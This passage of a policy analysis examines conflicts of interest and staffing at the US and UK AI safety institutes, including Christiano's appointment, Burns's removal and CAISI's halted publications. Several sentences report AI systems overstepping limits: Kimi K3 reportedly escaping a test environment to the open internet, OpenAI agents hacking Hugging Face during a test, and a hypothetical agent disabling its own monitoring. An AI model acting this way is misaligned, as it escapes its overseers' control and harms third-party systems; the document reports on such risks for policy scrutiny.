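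The history of access suggests that former colleagues played a smaller part in securing it. Sunak obtained the companies' first promises before Irving or Leung joined. Neither came from Anthropic, yet Anthropic also included the institute in its pre-release tests until September 2026. Leung was still the full-time chief technology officer when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Less than two weeks after Leung gave up that post, Narayan announced that access was secure.

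She may have helped in private, but politicians and the King got the public credit. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. In his speech, Narayan mentioned talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. When a company is free to choose, it can decide to share a model because former colleagues trust each other. But if Anthropic was following a White House request in September, its researchers' good opinion of the institute would have made little difference.

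## Paul Christiano and the first US institute, 2024 to 2025

In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Christiano had advised the UK taskforce the year before. He had also published estimates of how likely AI is to end in catastrophe, so readers can compare what a lab-trained researcher believed on arrival with what his institute then published.

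Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. There he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give more of the kind they prefer. After OpenAI, he founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and started a project to test companies' models from outside. The project later moved to METR, another non-profit.

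In 2023 Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, helped test whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself and keep running without human help. The centre found the model "ineffective" at this, according to an Ars Technica article reposted on NewsBlur. It reported this reassuring result even though Christiano thought the long-term danger was considerable.

He also had a connection to Anthropic that was more recent than his job at OpenAI. Anthropic's board had chosen him as one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls the trustees "financially disinterested", so he should have had no stake in the company's profits as a trustee. He stepped down in April 2024 to join the institute, according to a company statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's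 Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Four months later, the institute agreed to test Anthropic's models. A critic could reasonably have asked whether a recent trustee should help judge them, but the Commerce Department's announcement mentioned neither the trust nor any conflict-of-interest rules he would follow.

### The reported revolt at NIST

In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported a different objection. It claimed that staff members and scientists at NIST, the institute's parent agency, had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism and to longtermism, a related view that prioritizes humanity's distant future, could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that officials had rushed him through the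 hiring process without anyone knowing.

The evidence for calling this a "revolt" was thin. VentureBeat based its account on unnamed sources, "at least two" of them, "with direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, and it quoted nobody who had made that threat.

Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not replied when the article appeared. Ars Technica reported that the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing. It also looked for public signs that NIST staff were considering resignation and found none. The closest thing to a response was the April announcement, in which NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, wrote that she was "very pleased" to welcome Christiano and the other new leaders. An agency head would write that about almost any appointee, so it does little to confirm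 or refute the report.

If the report was accurate, these staff objected to Christiano's beliefs about catastrophe and to the movement he was associated with, and were not accusing him of loyalty to OpenAI. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called him "extremely qualified" to test models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, but also understood why NIST scientists might be apprehensive. The agency was known for careful measurement, and it now had to evaluate what Kaushik called "hypothetical risks". There is no known case of an AI takeover that scientists could use to check a test, the way they use a known temperature to check a thermometer.

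Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, traced the problem to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. She told Ars Technica that the order had directed NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios", and that this had led to Christiano's appointment. She wanted people to worry about "what people do with technology, not what technology autonomously does". If she was right about the cause, appointing someone else would have changed little.

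In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties complained that NIST had not announced a competitive process for the institute's planned research grants. According to VentureBeat, the complaint was mainly about a possible grant to the RAND Corporation, a think tank with ties to the AI industry and effective altruism. Like Christiano, who joined the institute, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was one of Anthropic's five original trustees. Matheny left the trust that month to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. These ties do not show that Anthropic influenced the institute, but they were a more direct link to a developer than the beliefs that made headlines.

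### The other leaders

The institute announced seven leaders in early 2024, and Christiano is the only one for whom the announcements mention a job at a frontier AI developer. Kelly had been special assistant to the president for economic policy. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was NIST's chief AI adviser, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Advancing AI Initiatives, Secretary of Commerce Announces Key Executive Leadership* (2024).

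Mara Quintero Campbell, who ran operations, came from another part of the Commerce Department. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, directed an AI division at the University of Southern California and had managed research programmes for US defence and intelligence agencies. Rob Reich, a political scientist on leave from Stanford, advised the institute and handled relations with civil society groups. Mark Latonero, who led international work, had been deputy director of the White House's national AI office.

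Former company staff thus made up one in seven of the institute's leaders, a smaller share than at the UK institute, where both the chief scientist and the chief technology officer came from developers. But Christiano's job was to design and run the tests, so he probably had more influence over the findings than that fraction suggests. Araujo and colleagues report that the institute had around a dozen staff and $10 million in funding in October 2024. In a body that small, one expert could affect much of the technical work. However, Christiano shared technical leadership with Tabassi, who held the senior technical title and had come from within NIST.

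### Guidance on misuse

The institute set out its purpose in a strategic vision in May 2024. NIST summarised the document's philosophy in two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. These principles do not rank one danger above another, so someone who feared an AI takeover could accept them, and so could someone who cared only about biased hiring software.

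The U.S. AI Safety Institute's priorities are clearer in its draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), published in July 2024. The guidance is about people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. Its examples include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, deception, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. In a note, the institute said the document did not cover accidental harms to public safety.

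A model that acted on its own would not fit the method either. A developer first lists "threat profiles", each describing a dangerous ability, the people who might exploit it and what they might do with it. One profile might describe a small group that wants a model's help to make a biological weapon. The developer estimates how much harm the group could do, decides how much risk to accept, and tests the model before release to see whether the risk is within that limit. If an AI system copied itself to another computer against its operators' wishes, the developer would have no malicious user to put in the profile. Some of the recommended protections would still help, since strict controls on a model's weights make it harder for either a person or the model itself to copy them.

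The draft comes closest to discussing loss of control in a definition taken from Biden's executive order, which counted among dual-use models those that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The corresponding item in the institute's own list of dangers is the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation", which makes deception something a person does with a model's help. Biden signed the order about six months before Christiano's appointment, so the official text on this point became narrower after Christiano arrived.

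The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, welcomed the draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), but said that future guidance should also address accidents and misalignment.

The companies' influence is easier to see in the draft's method than in its choice of risks. In its advice on threat profiles, the institute cited the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In these frameworks, each company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections must be in place before it goes further. The institute recommended a similar process and let each company decide what level of risk was unacceptable.

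This approach also matches Christiano's published views. In October 2023 he wrote that sufficiently good "responsible scaling policies", Anthropic's name for its framework, "could dramatically reduce risk". He also thought regulation would be necessary, and that even very good policies would leave some danger. But the draft names no individual authors, and three leading developers had already published frameworks of this kind, so the institute might have chosen the same method without him.

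Parts of the draft would have been burdensome for a company to follow. The institute advised developers to adjust or halt work on a model until they could manage the risk of theft, and suggested that if no practical safeguard was enough, it might be right not to develop the model at all. It also recommended outside testers who were "meaningfully independent from the model developer". The recommendations were voluntary, so a company could adopt the easier ones and ignore the rest.

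The institute was also cautious about alarming results. It warned that cheap early tests can suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests do not confirm, and that criminals may already have tools that suit them better than an AI model. A team trying to exaggerate the danger would have had little reason to include either warning.

### Agreements and joint tests

In August 2024 the institute signed its access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced that the agreements would allow joint research on "capabilities and safety risks" across "a range of risk areas", but did not name loss of control or any other specific risk. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to give the two companies feedback on how to make their models safer. Its testers would therefore both evaluate models and advise on them. These roles can conflict, because someone who has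 suggested an improvement may be too ready to conclude that it worked.

Christiano had past connections to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that signed. But NIST said the planned tests would build on voluntary commitments that leading developers had already made to the Biden administration, so both companies had reasons to sign regardless of who ran the tests.

The British and American institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and reported on them in November and December 2024. They tested both models' skill in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. Loss of control was not a separate category, but the AI development tests were the most relevant to it because they bear on recursive self-improvement, the UK directors' main worry in 2026. Far more capable models have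 since replaced both systems, so the tests are now mainly a record of what the two governments thought worth measuring in 2024.

### Christiano's estimates and the official view

Christiano had been much more explicit about loss of control when writing for himself. In a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted by Ars Technica, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. That included a 15% chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans built, and the other seven percentage points presumably cover systems built by other AI systems. He also estimated a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that period.

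These outcomes overlap, so the percentages cannot be added. Christiano thought AI systems might take over without killing everyone, and that AI might speed up technological change so much that something else killed people soon afterwards. He presented the numbers to communicate his beliefs, not as the output of a calibrated model. He wrote that only the 15% figure was related to his day job, and he did not recommend that others defer even to that one. Timnit Gebru, who founded an AI research institute after Google fired her, accused him of picking "random numbers".

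The draft guidance does not include Christiano's forecasts. It gives no probability of catastrophe and leaves out the kind of takeover whose likelihood he had estimated. NIST scientists who feared for the agency's objectivity would have found little of his "doom" in it. The document deals with what people do with technology, which is close to the subject Bender had asked for.

The institute's instructions may explain this. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), Christiano's job was to test for "capabilities of national security concern", and the executive order had specified what kind of guidelines the Commerce Department should write. Misuse is also easier to measure than loss of control, because a biologist can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen. Colleagues may also have overruled Christiano, or the press coverage that spring may have made managers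 wary of mentioning catastrophe.

Christiano may simply have agreed with the choice. He had written that the current level of risk was low enough for companies to keep developing AI, provided they had a good plan to detect growing danger and react to it. He also argued that any pause that wasn't unified and global would have significant downsides. Critics who suspect that officials trained at AI companies accept continued development could see this as an example, though Christiano also published an estimate that the chance of an AI takeover was more than one in five.

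The published texts also may not show all of his influence. He could have affected which unpublished tests the institute ran, including whether it tested new models for the ability to replicate autonomously, as his non-profit had done with GPT-4.

### The departures of early 2025

Donald Trump repealed Biden's executive order when he returned to office in January 2025. The order had called for leading companies to share safety test results with the government, according to the South China Morning Post's *Head of US AI Safety Institute to leave as Trump shifts course*. The repeal left the institute in place but more reliant on its voluntary agreements.

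Kelly, who later joined Anthropic, left in the first week of February, as Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported. Two weeks later, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Fortune (2025) concluded that the institute was "effectively done for". It is unclear when Christiano left. NIST's profile of him, last updated in April 2024, gives no end date, and there is no known public announcement of his departure.

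Fortune's judgement proved too pessimistic. According to NIST, the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. CAISI kept the voluntary testing of companies' models, and in July 2026 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) still described it as "the federal AI testing institute".

The guidance on misuse also remained active after Kelly left. The institute had released a second draft in January 2025, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts, and set a 15 March deadline for public comments, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. An update to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, described the draft as still active in August 2025.

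The new administration also kept much of the institute's focus on particular risks. The US centre's stated priorities of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons closely match the main examples in the 2024 draft.

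## Collin Burns's removal and the US centre since June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as a break with the Biden years. In it, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits.

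The centre kept its main job of testing models under voluntary agreements. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

Lutnick's department told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but did not define "demonstrable". A tester can demonstrate that a model explains how to grow a pathogen, but nobody can demonstrate a permanent loss of control before it happens, so a strict reading excludes the most serious version of that risk. A looser reading would include warning signs, such as an agent that switches off its own monitoring during a test. The instruction closest to loss of control is to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious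 behavior", but it covers only AI systems from adversary countries.

The statement also gave CAISI the job of representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This conflicts with its testing work, because publishing a serious flaw in an American model would give those governments a reason to regulate it. The conflict would exist even if nobody at the centre had ever worked for an AI company.

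### Four days in April 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He had joined Anthropic in December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile, as cited by the government technology news site MeriTalk. Later that month, the department announced a different director, Chris Fall.

The Trump administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had told the Pentagon it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". But the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the same time.

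There are two accounts of what happened to Burns. The Washington Post, as MeriTalk summarises it, reported that he was already director when officials asked him to resign, after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, wrote that Burns was still being onboarded when the Commerce Department selected Fall. In her version, a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told him the department had decided to move in a different direction.

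The accounts may not conflict on timing. New federal employees often have forms and checks to complete in their first week, so Burns could have started the job while the department was still processing him. According to a note at the end of Mitchell's article, it also originally said that he would leave CAISI, which implies that he had joined it.

The two accounts differ more on who made the decision. The Post reports that the White House acted because of Anthropic, while Mitchell says the Commerce Department changed its mind and gives no reason. Most later reports follow the Post. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, says that the White House stepped in four days into Burns's tenure, and that observers attributed this partly to the White House's dislike of Anthropic. These reports may all rest on the same original sources, so their agreement adds little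 evidence.

The Post's account is odd in one respect, because Burns's public profile listed his job at Anthropic and the White House could easily have found it. Either its staff did not check, or the Commerce Department chose him without consulting them. The second explanation would fit both accounts, because the department would have had to reverse its own choice once the White House objected.

### What US law requires of an official with shares

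Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know that it will affect their own financial interests. The law also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child, and any organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job. Violations carry up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is wilful.

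If the director of CAISI owned $1 million of Anthropic shares, overseeing a test of an Anthropic model would be a particular matter, and a bad result could directly lower the value of the shares. Writing guidance for all frontier developers could also be a particular matter, because it would affect a small, identifiable industry. The director could stay out of such work, but that would leave little of the job. An agency can grant a written waiver if it judges the interest too small to affect the official's conduct. Federal rules also exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares, but Anthropic was a private company. Selling the shares would therefore have been the only practical solution for most directors.

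Burns reportedly gave up Anthropic shares to take the post, although neither Mitchell nor MeriTalk mentions this. If he did, he removed the most obvious conflict of interest before he started. He may also have given up a lot of money for a job that lasted four days, since people who give up shares in a private company usually can't buy them back.

Selling shares would not have resolved every ethics concern, because a separate federal rule covers the appearance of bias. For a year after leaving an employer, an official should not normally work on a matter in which that employer is a party if a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality. The agency can authorise the work if the government's need outweighs the concern. Burns came almost straight from Anthropic, so for about a year he would have needed either that permission or a deputy to handle tests of Anthropic's models.

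### What the removal protected

There was a reasonable case for choosing someone else. Anthropic was one of the most important companies that CAISI tested, and a director who had to avoid work involving it for a year would have missed much of what the centre did. The government was also in court with the company. If Burns had approved a favourable report on an Anthropic model, officials might have doubted the report and Anthropic's lawyers might have quoted it in the case.

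But all of this was already true when the department chose him. An agency worried about impartiality would normally raise the problem before hiring someone, and would consider recusal or a different post before dismissal. No account of the case mentions that he was offered either.

The treatment of other staff also suggests that the administration was not applying a general rule against people who had worked at AI companies. Transformer reported in July 2026 that Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who joined in 2024, was still the centre's head of AI safety. He had also been a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Officials could defend treating the two men differently, because Christiano's connections were older than Burns's and his post was less senior. But a government mainly worried about the influence of AI companies would have had reason to review Christiano's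 position too.

If the Post's account is right, the removal mostly protected the administration's position in its quarrel with Anthropic. It also reduced Anthropic's potential influence over the centre, but the reason was the quarrel, and a researcher from a company on better terms with the government might have kept the job. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the specific justification (Khanna 2026). The department had publicly praised Fall without explaining what was wrong with Burns.

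The removal also gave the remaining staff a reason to worry about how the White House would see their findings. A tester who judged an Anthropic model to be safer than its rivals might now fear being seen as sympathetic to the company. That pressure would not appear on any ethics form, but it would distort results as surely as a shareholding would.

### Fall's three months

Fall had no known career at an AI company, so he was independent by the standard that apparently disqualified Burns. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government.

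This did not bring the centre much influence. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* recounts that in June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, to foreign users. CAISI is part of that department and seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier. Yet Transformer found that its results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest between people with influence over the president. They included the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and David Sacks, a technology investor who had been Trump's AI adviser. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) says Wiles was receptive to Bessent's concern about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and credits her with helping to reopen communication with Anthropic.

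The department lifted the restrictions after about two weeks. According to Mitchell, Anthropic said at the time that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the company reported their view accurately, the centre's staff were still willing to reach a conclusion that helped a company the administration disliked. But the public learned of this judgement from the company that benefited from it. CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments, so outsiders could not check how many attacks the researchers had tried or whether they had added reservations.

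Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce Department official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, though the department had called him simply "the next Director" in its April statement. Khanna's letter cited press reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns. The department described Fall's departure as a resignation, and the public evidence that he was dismissed is much weaker than the evidence that Burns was.

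Arvind Raman became acting director. He had been an engineering dean at Purdue University and had led NIST, the centre's parent agency, since 30 June. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November, and Raman was still doing both jobs.

### The end of published evaluations

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. Budd (2026), a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd, describes its main provisions. The order required the treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the federal cyber security agency to create a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well AI models can hack. They would also decide how capable a model had to be before the process covered it. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

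Budd did not list the Commerce Department among the agencies. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until the government had put the order into effect. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in an advocacy group's record of government actions, criticised this as the removal of public data on political grounds. It also said that the centre had already published more than 40 evaluations. That is probably a misreading, because NIST had said only that the centre had completed more than 40, including some on unreleased models.

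There is good reason to classify some of this work, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into a bank could help criminals repeat the attack. But Lutnick's 2025 statement had given CAISI the job of leading unclassified evaluations, and a testing body can publish its conclusions while leaving out dangerous details. Budd supported the NSA's role but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help companies and outside researchers improve their own tests.

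The halt was not complete at first. In July CAISI and the UK institute released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Khanna, they found that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". But he complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan had called for it to study them and publish the results where appropriate. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether.

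### Chinese and American models

Even before the halt, the centre reported on Chinese models much more openly than on American ones. On 25 September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that the centre had found security problems in the two companies' systems. The notice did not describe the problems, and referred readers to the companies' blogs for the improvements they had made. Five days later, the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek under its own name, with "Shortcomings and Risks" in the title. It published another, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026.

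Some of this difference has an innocent explanation. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so CAISI could download and test them without asking permission or promising confidentiality. OpenAI and Anthropic share models voluntarily, often before release, and a company needs time to fix a flaw before others learn how to exploit it. A quiet fix may therefore serve users of an American model better than a public warning.

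Still, the centre's predecessor had published reports on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, so voluntary access did not always prevent publication. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect directions from Lutnick and Trump's AI plan. It is unclear whether the new terms affected publication. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements later that month without explanation.

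Transformer also compared the documents that companies publish about their models. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable mentioned several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found, and none that CAISI had found. The UK institute had more testers and may simply have found more. CAISI may also have reported flaws that the companies chose not to list, or that the government wanted to keep secret.

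Whatever the cause, this arrangement suits American developers. The US government publicises DeepSeek's weaknesses, while the public learns about OpenAI's mostly from OpenAI. The centre risks little by criticising Chinese models, because no company that gives it early access will resent the criticism, and it may even help those companies. Sacks argued in July that the push to restrict Chinese models mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competitors.

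A fairer comparison would use the same tests for American and Chinese models and report both sets of results in equal detail. If DeepSeek's model obeyed a malicious instruction in 40 of 100 attempts, readers would need to know whether an American model did so in 5 or 35. Budd praised the centre for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones. But a comparison written to help businesses avoid what he called "unsafe Chinese platforms" may not include tests for dangers that only the American models have.

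### What the centre has said about loss of control

Loss of control is almost absent from the centre's known public statements since June 2025. It does not appear in the founding statement, and the work on OpenAI and Anthropic that NIST announced in September 2025 was about security. Budd describes the DeepSeek evaluations as covering capability and security vulnerabilities.

Kimi K3 shows how this focus can miss the problem. The July assessment tested whether the model's safeguards would stop it from attempting a cyber attack, which mainly matters if a person wants to misuse it. In August, according to Khanna, the same model escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. The researcher who reported this said Kimi K3 was very good at following a goal "by any means necessary". Testing safeguards against hacking would give some warning of such behaviour, but measuring it requires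 observing what the model does when nobody has told it to hack.

The new classified process may have the same gap because, as Budd describes it, officials will measure how well a model can hack.

The gap became more worrying on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test. At a House hearing the next day, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, called the episode a "loss of control at OpenAI" and said it underlined the urgency of CAISI's mission, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre had lost its director two days earlier and was under orders not to publish. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had "kept a low profile" on safety testing even as companies disclosed such attacks.

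The administration did address the subject in the accord that Trump and the AI companies signed that September. The companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", Hindustan Times reported, and agreed to let independent auditors assess whether the systems worked as intended. This is the closest a recent US government document comes to describing loss of control, but the promise is the companies' own, and it gives the centre no stated role in checking whether they keep it. Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to set up their own evaluations or hire outside evaluators.

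The centre's newest name, CAISSI, includes the words "super intelligence", which Trump uses for AI in general. The name could mislead readers, because researchers often use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, which many of them fear losing control of. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's ordinary page about AI with a changed title, and its description still lists research, testing, guidelines and standards. The centre therefore did not take on a new interest in the danger of losing control of AI when it was renamed.

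The silence is more revealing because Christiano worked there. He had put the chance of an AI takeover at more than one in five, and he was still head of AI safety more than a year after the change to CAISI. Its public documents do not reflect that estimate. He may have raised his concerns in unpublished tests or private advice, but hiring someone with strong views about loss of control clearly did not make those views official.

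### Money, staff and a bill in Congress

Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two. Transformer puts the centre's total for the year at about $15 million, because it can also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The UK institute has almost six times that amount.

The centre's exact staff numbers are hard to establish. Transformer wrote that the UK institute had more than three times as many people. CAISI had about 30 if the British total was a little over 100, but could have had almost 50 if that total was nearer 150 with policy and operations staff included. The Associated Press reported departures but did not say how many.

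Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Obernolte's hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He wanted the centre to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". But the Burns case makes such recruitment harder, because a researcher thinking of leaving a well-paid job must now consider whether the White House will soon stop approving of their old employer.

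Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million a year, slightly more than the British institute receives. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact need. Two people told Transformer that the obstacle was a House rule limiting how much money the committee could authorise.

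The centre exists because a commerce secretary decided to keep it, and another could close it. A law would make closing it harder and might reassure recruits who want a stable job. According to Transformer, however, the bill would mostly let the centre continue its current work, and no company or federal agency is legally obliged to follow its advice. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some members of Congress had discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth can conflict with a finding that a profitable product is unsafe.

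### Two readings of White House control

The White House may have begun helping to run the centre in the month that Burns left. On 12 October 2026 CNA summarised a report by the news site The Information, in which a senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to "co-manage" the centre six months earlier. If that is right, Cairncross was already one of its managers when he told it to stop publishing in June. Budd apparently saw Cairncross and Kratsios as the people in charge, since he addressed his request to them and only copied in Lutnick.

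The same report said that the administration planned to move three senior officials, whom it did not name, from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the two men. In November, the Associated Press described only an informal reporting line. It is unclear whether the formal move took place. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that this will politicise the findings. Without changing any numbers, a White House official could have the testers examine an unpopular company's model first, or release a reassuring result and withhold a worrying one. Such influence could favour companies in general, by hiding their models' faults, or punish a particular one. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that requires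 secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Cairncross's office reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic that September to keep new models from Britain, which shows that it will use access to models for the government's own purposes.

No one has publicly identified a test result that the White House altered. This is weak reassurance, because the results remain unpublished and outsiders would need to see both the original and final findings to detect a change.

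Others think the centre could gain from being closer to power, and they can point to the events of June. CAISI was then inside the Commerce Department and had tested a model that the department was about to restrict, yet it barely affected the outcome. Officials who report to Cairncross and Kratsios might get such test results to decision-makers in time to matter. A White House official told The Information that the move was planned because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Kratsios, who would be one of the managers, had already publicly supported a larger budget.

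So far, the drawbacks are easier to see than the benefits. In November the centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing, and still had a regular budget of $10 million. It may have gained influence over decisions that remain secret. But when Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal AI policy, he chose its leaders from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none from the Commerce Department, which houses the centre.

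## Officials who left for the AI companies

Collin Burns came to the US centre from an AI company, so his conflict of interest was visible before he started. An official who has never worked for a developer can have a similar conflict if they hope to work for one next, and no disclosure form will show it.

Suppose a tester believes that a company job would pay £500,000 a year more than the government does, and that signing a harsh report would lower her chance of an offer by ten percentage points. The report would cost her £50,000 in expected pay for each year she might have held the job. She can't sell this interest as Ian Hogarth sold his shares, and she may not notice it affecting her choice of words. An official who writes policy may hope for a job at any of several developers. That gives him a reason to avoid proposals they all dislike, such as a power to halt training, though no reason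 to favour one developer over the others.

Another problem is that officials take knowledge with them when they leave. A tester who left the UK institute for Anthropic would know which tasks the institute uses to look for dangerous abilities, and perhaps what it had found in OpenAI's unreleased models. If Anthropic then trained its next model on similar tasks, the institute's results would become less reliable.

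### Elizabeth Kelly and the institutes' researchers

Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, is not known to have worked at an AI developer before leading it. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* lists her previous work in government and at Capital One's investment business. In March 2025 she joined Anthropic, whose models her institute had tested, according to The Daily Beast.

Her title there is Head of Beneficial Deployments, and she still held it in December 2025, when Fortune published Kelly (2025), an article about the company's work with nonprofits. The job doesn't seem to involve lobbying or testing.

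Only about a month separated the two jobs, so it is reasonable to ask whether she already hoped to work for Anthropic while her institute was testing its models. There is no public evidence that she did, and it is unclear when she and the company began to talk. One published result counts against the suspicion. In late 2024, around the time Trump's election made it likely she would soon need another job, her institute and its British counterpart reported that testers could routinely defeat the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude. A director trying to please the company would have had a reason to delay or soften that report.

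Researchers' moves are much harder to trace than directors'. Neither institute is known to publish where its staff go, so it is unclear how many have left for the companies. The best-documented departures from the UK institute are those of Geoffrey Irving and several colleagues, who started a nonprofit. But people announce a new organisation when they found one, while a tester who joins OpenAI may only update a LinkedIn profile, so the lack of well-known cases is poor evidence that few researchers have joined the companies.

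### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Matt Clifford helped found the UK institute but was not one of its testers. DSIT still listed him as the institute's vice-chair in February 2025. He also wrote the Starmer government's plan for AI and advised the prime minister on it until the end of July 2025, when he left for personal reasons, according to Markson. Throughout this time he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science.

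On 2 September 2026 Clifford announced he was joining Anthropic as managing director for international affairs. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* describes the job as full-time. The Stack reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, as part of a 70-person policy team. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 the day before, for American organisations only, so one of the governments he would deal with had just lost early access to the company's newest model.

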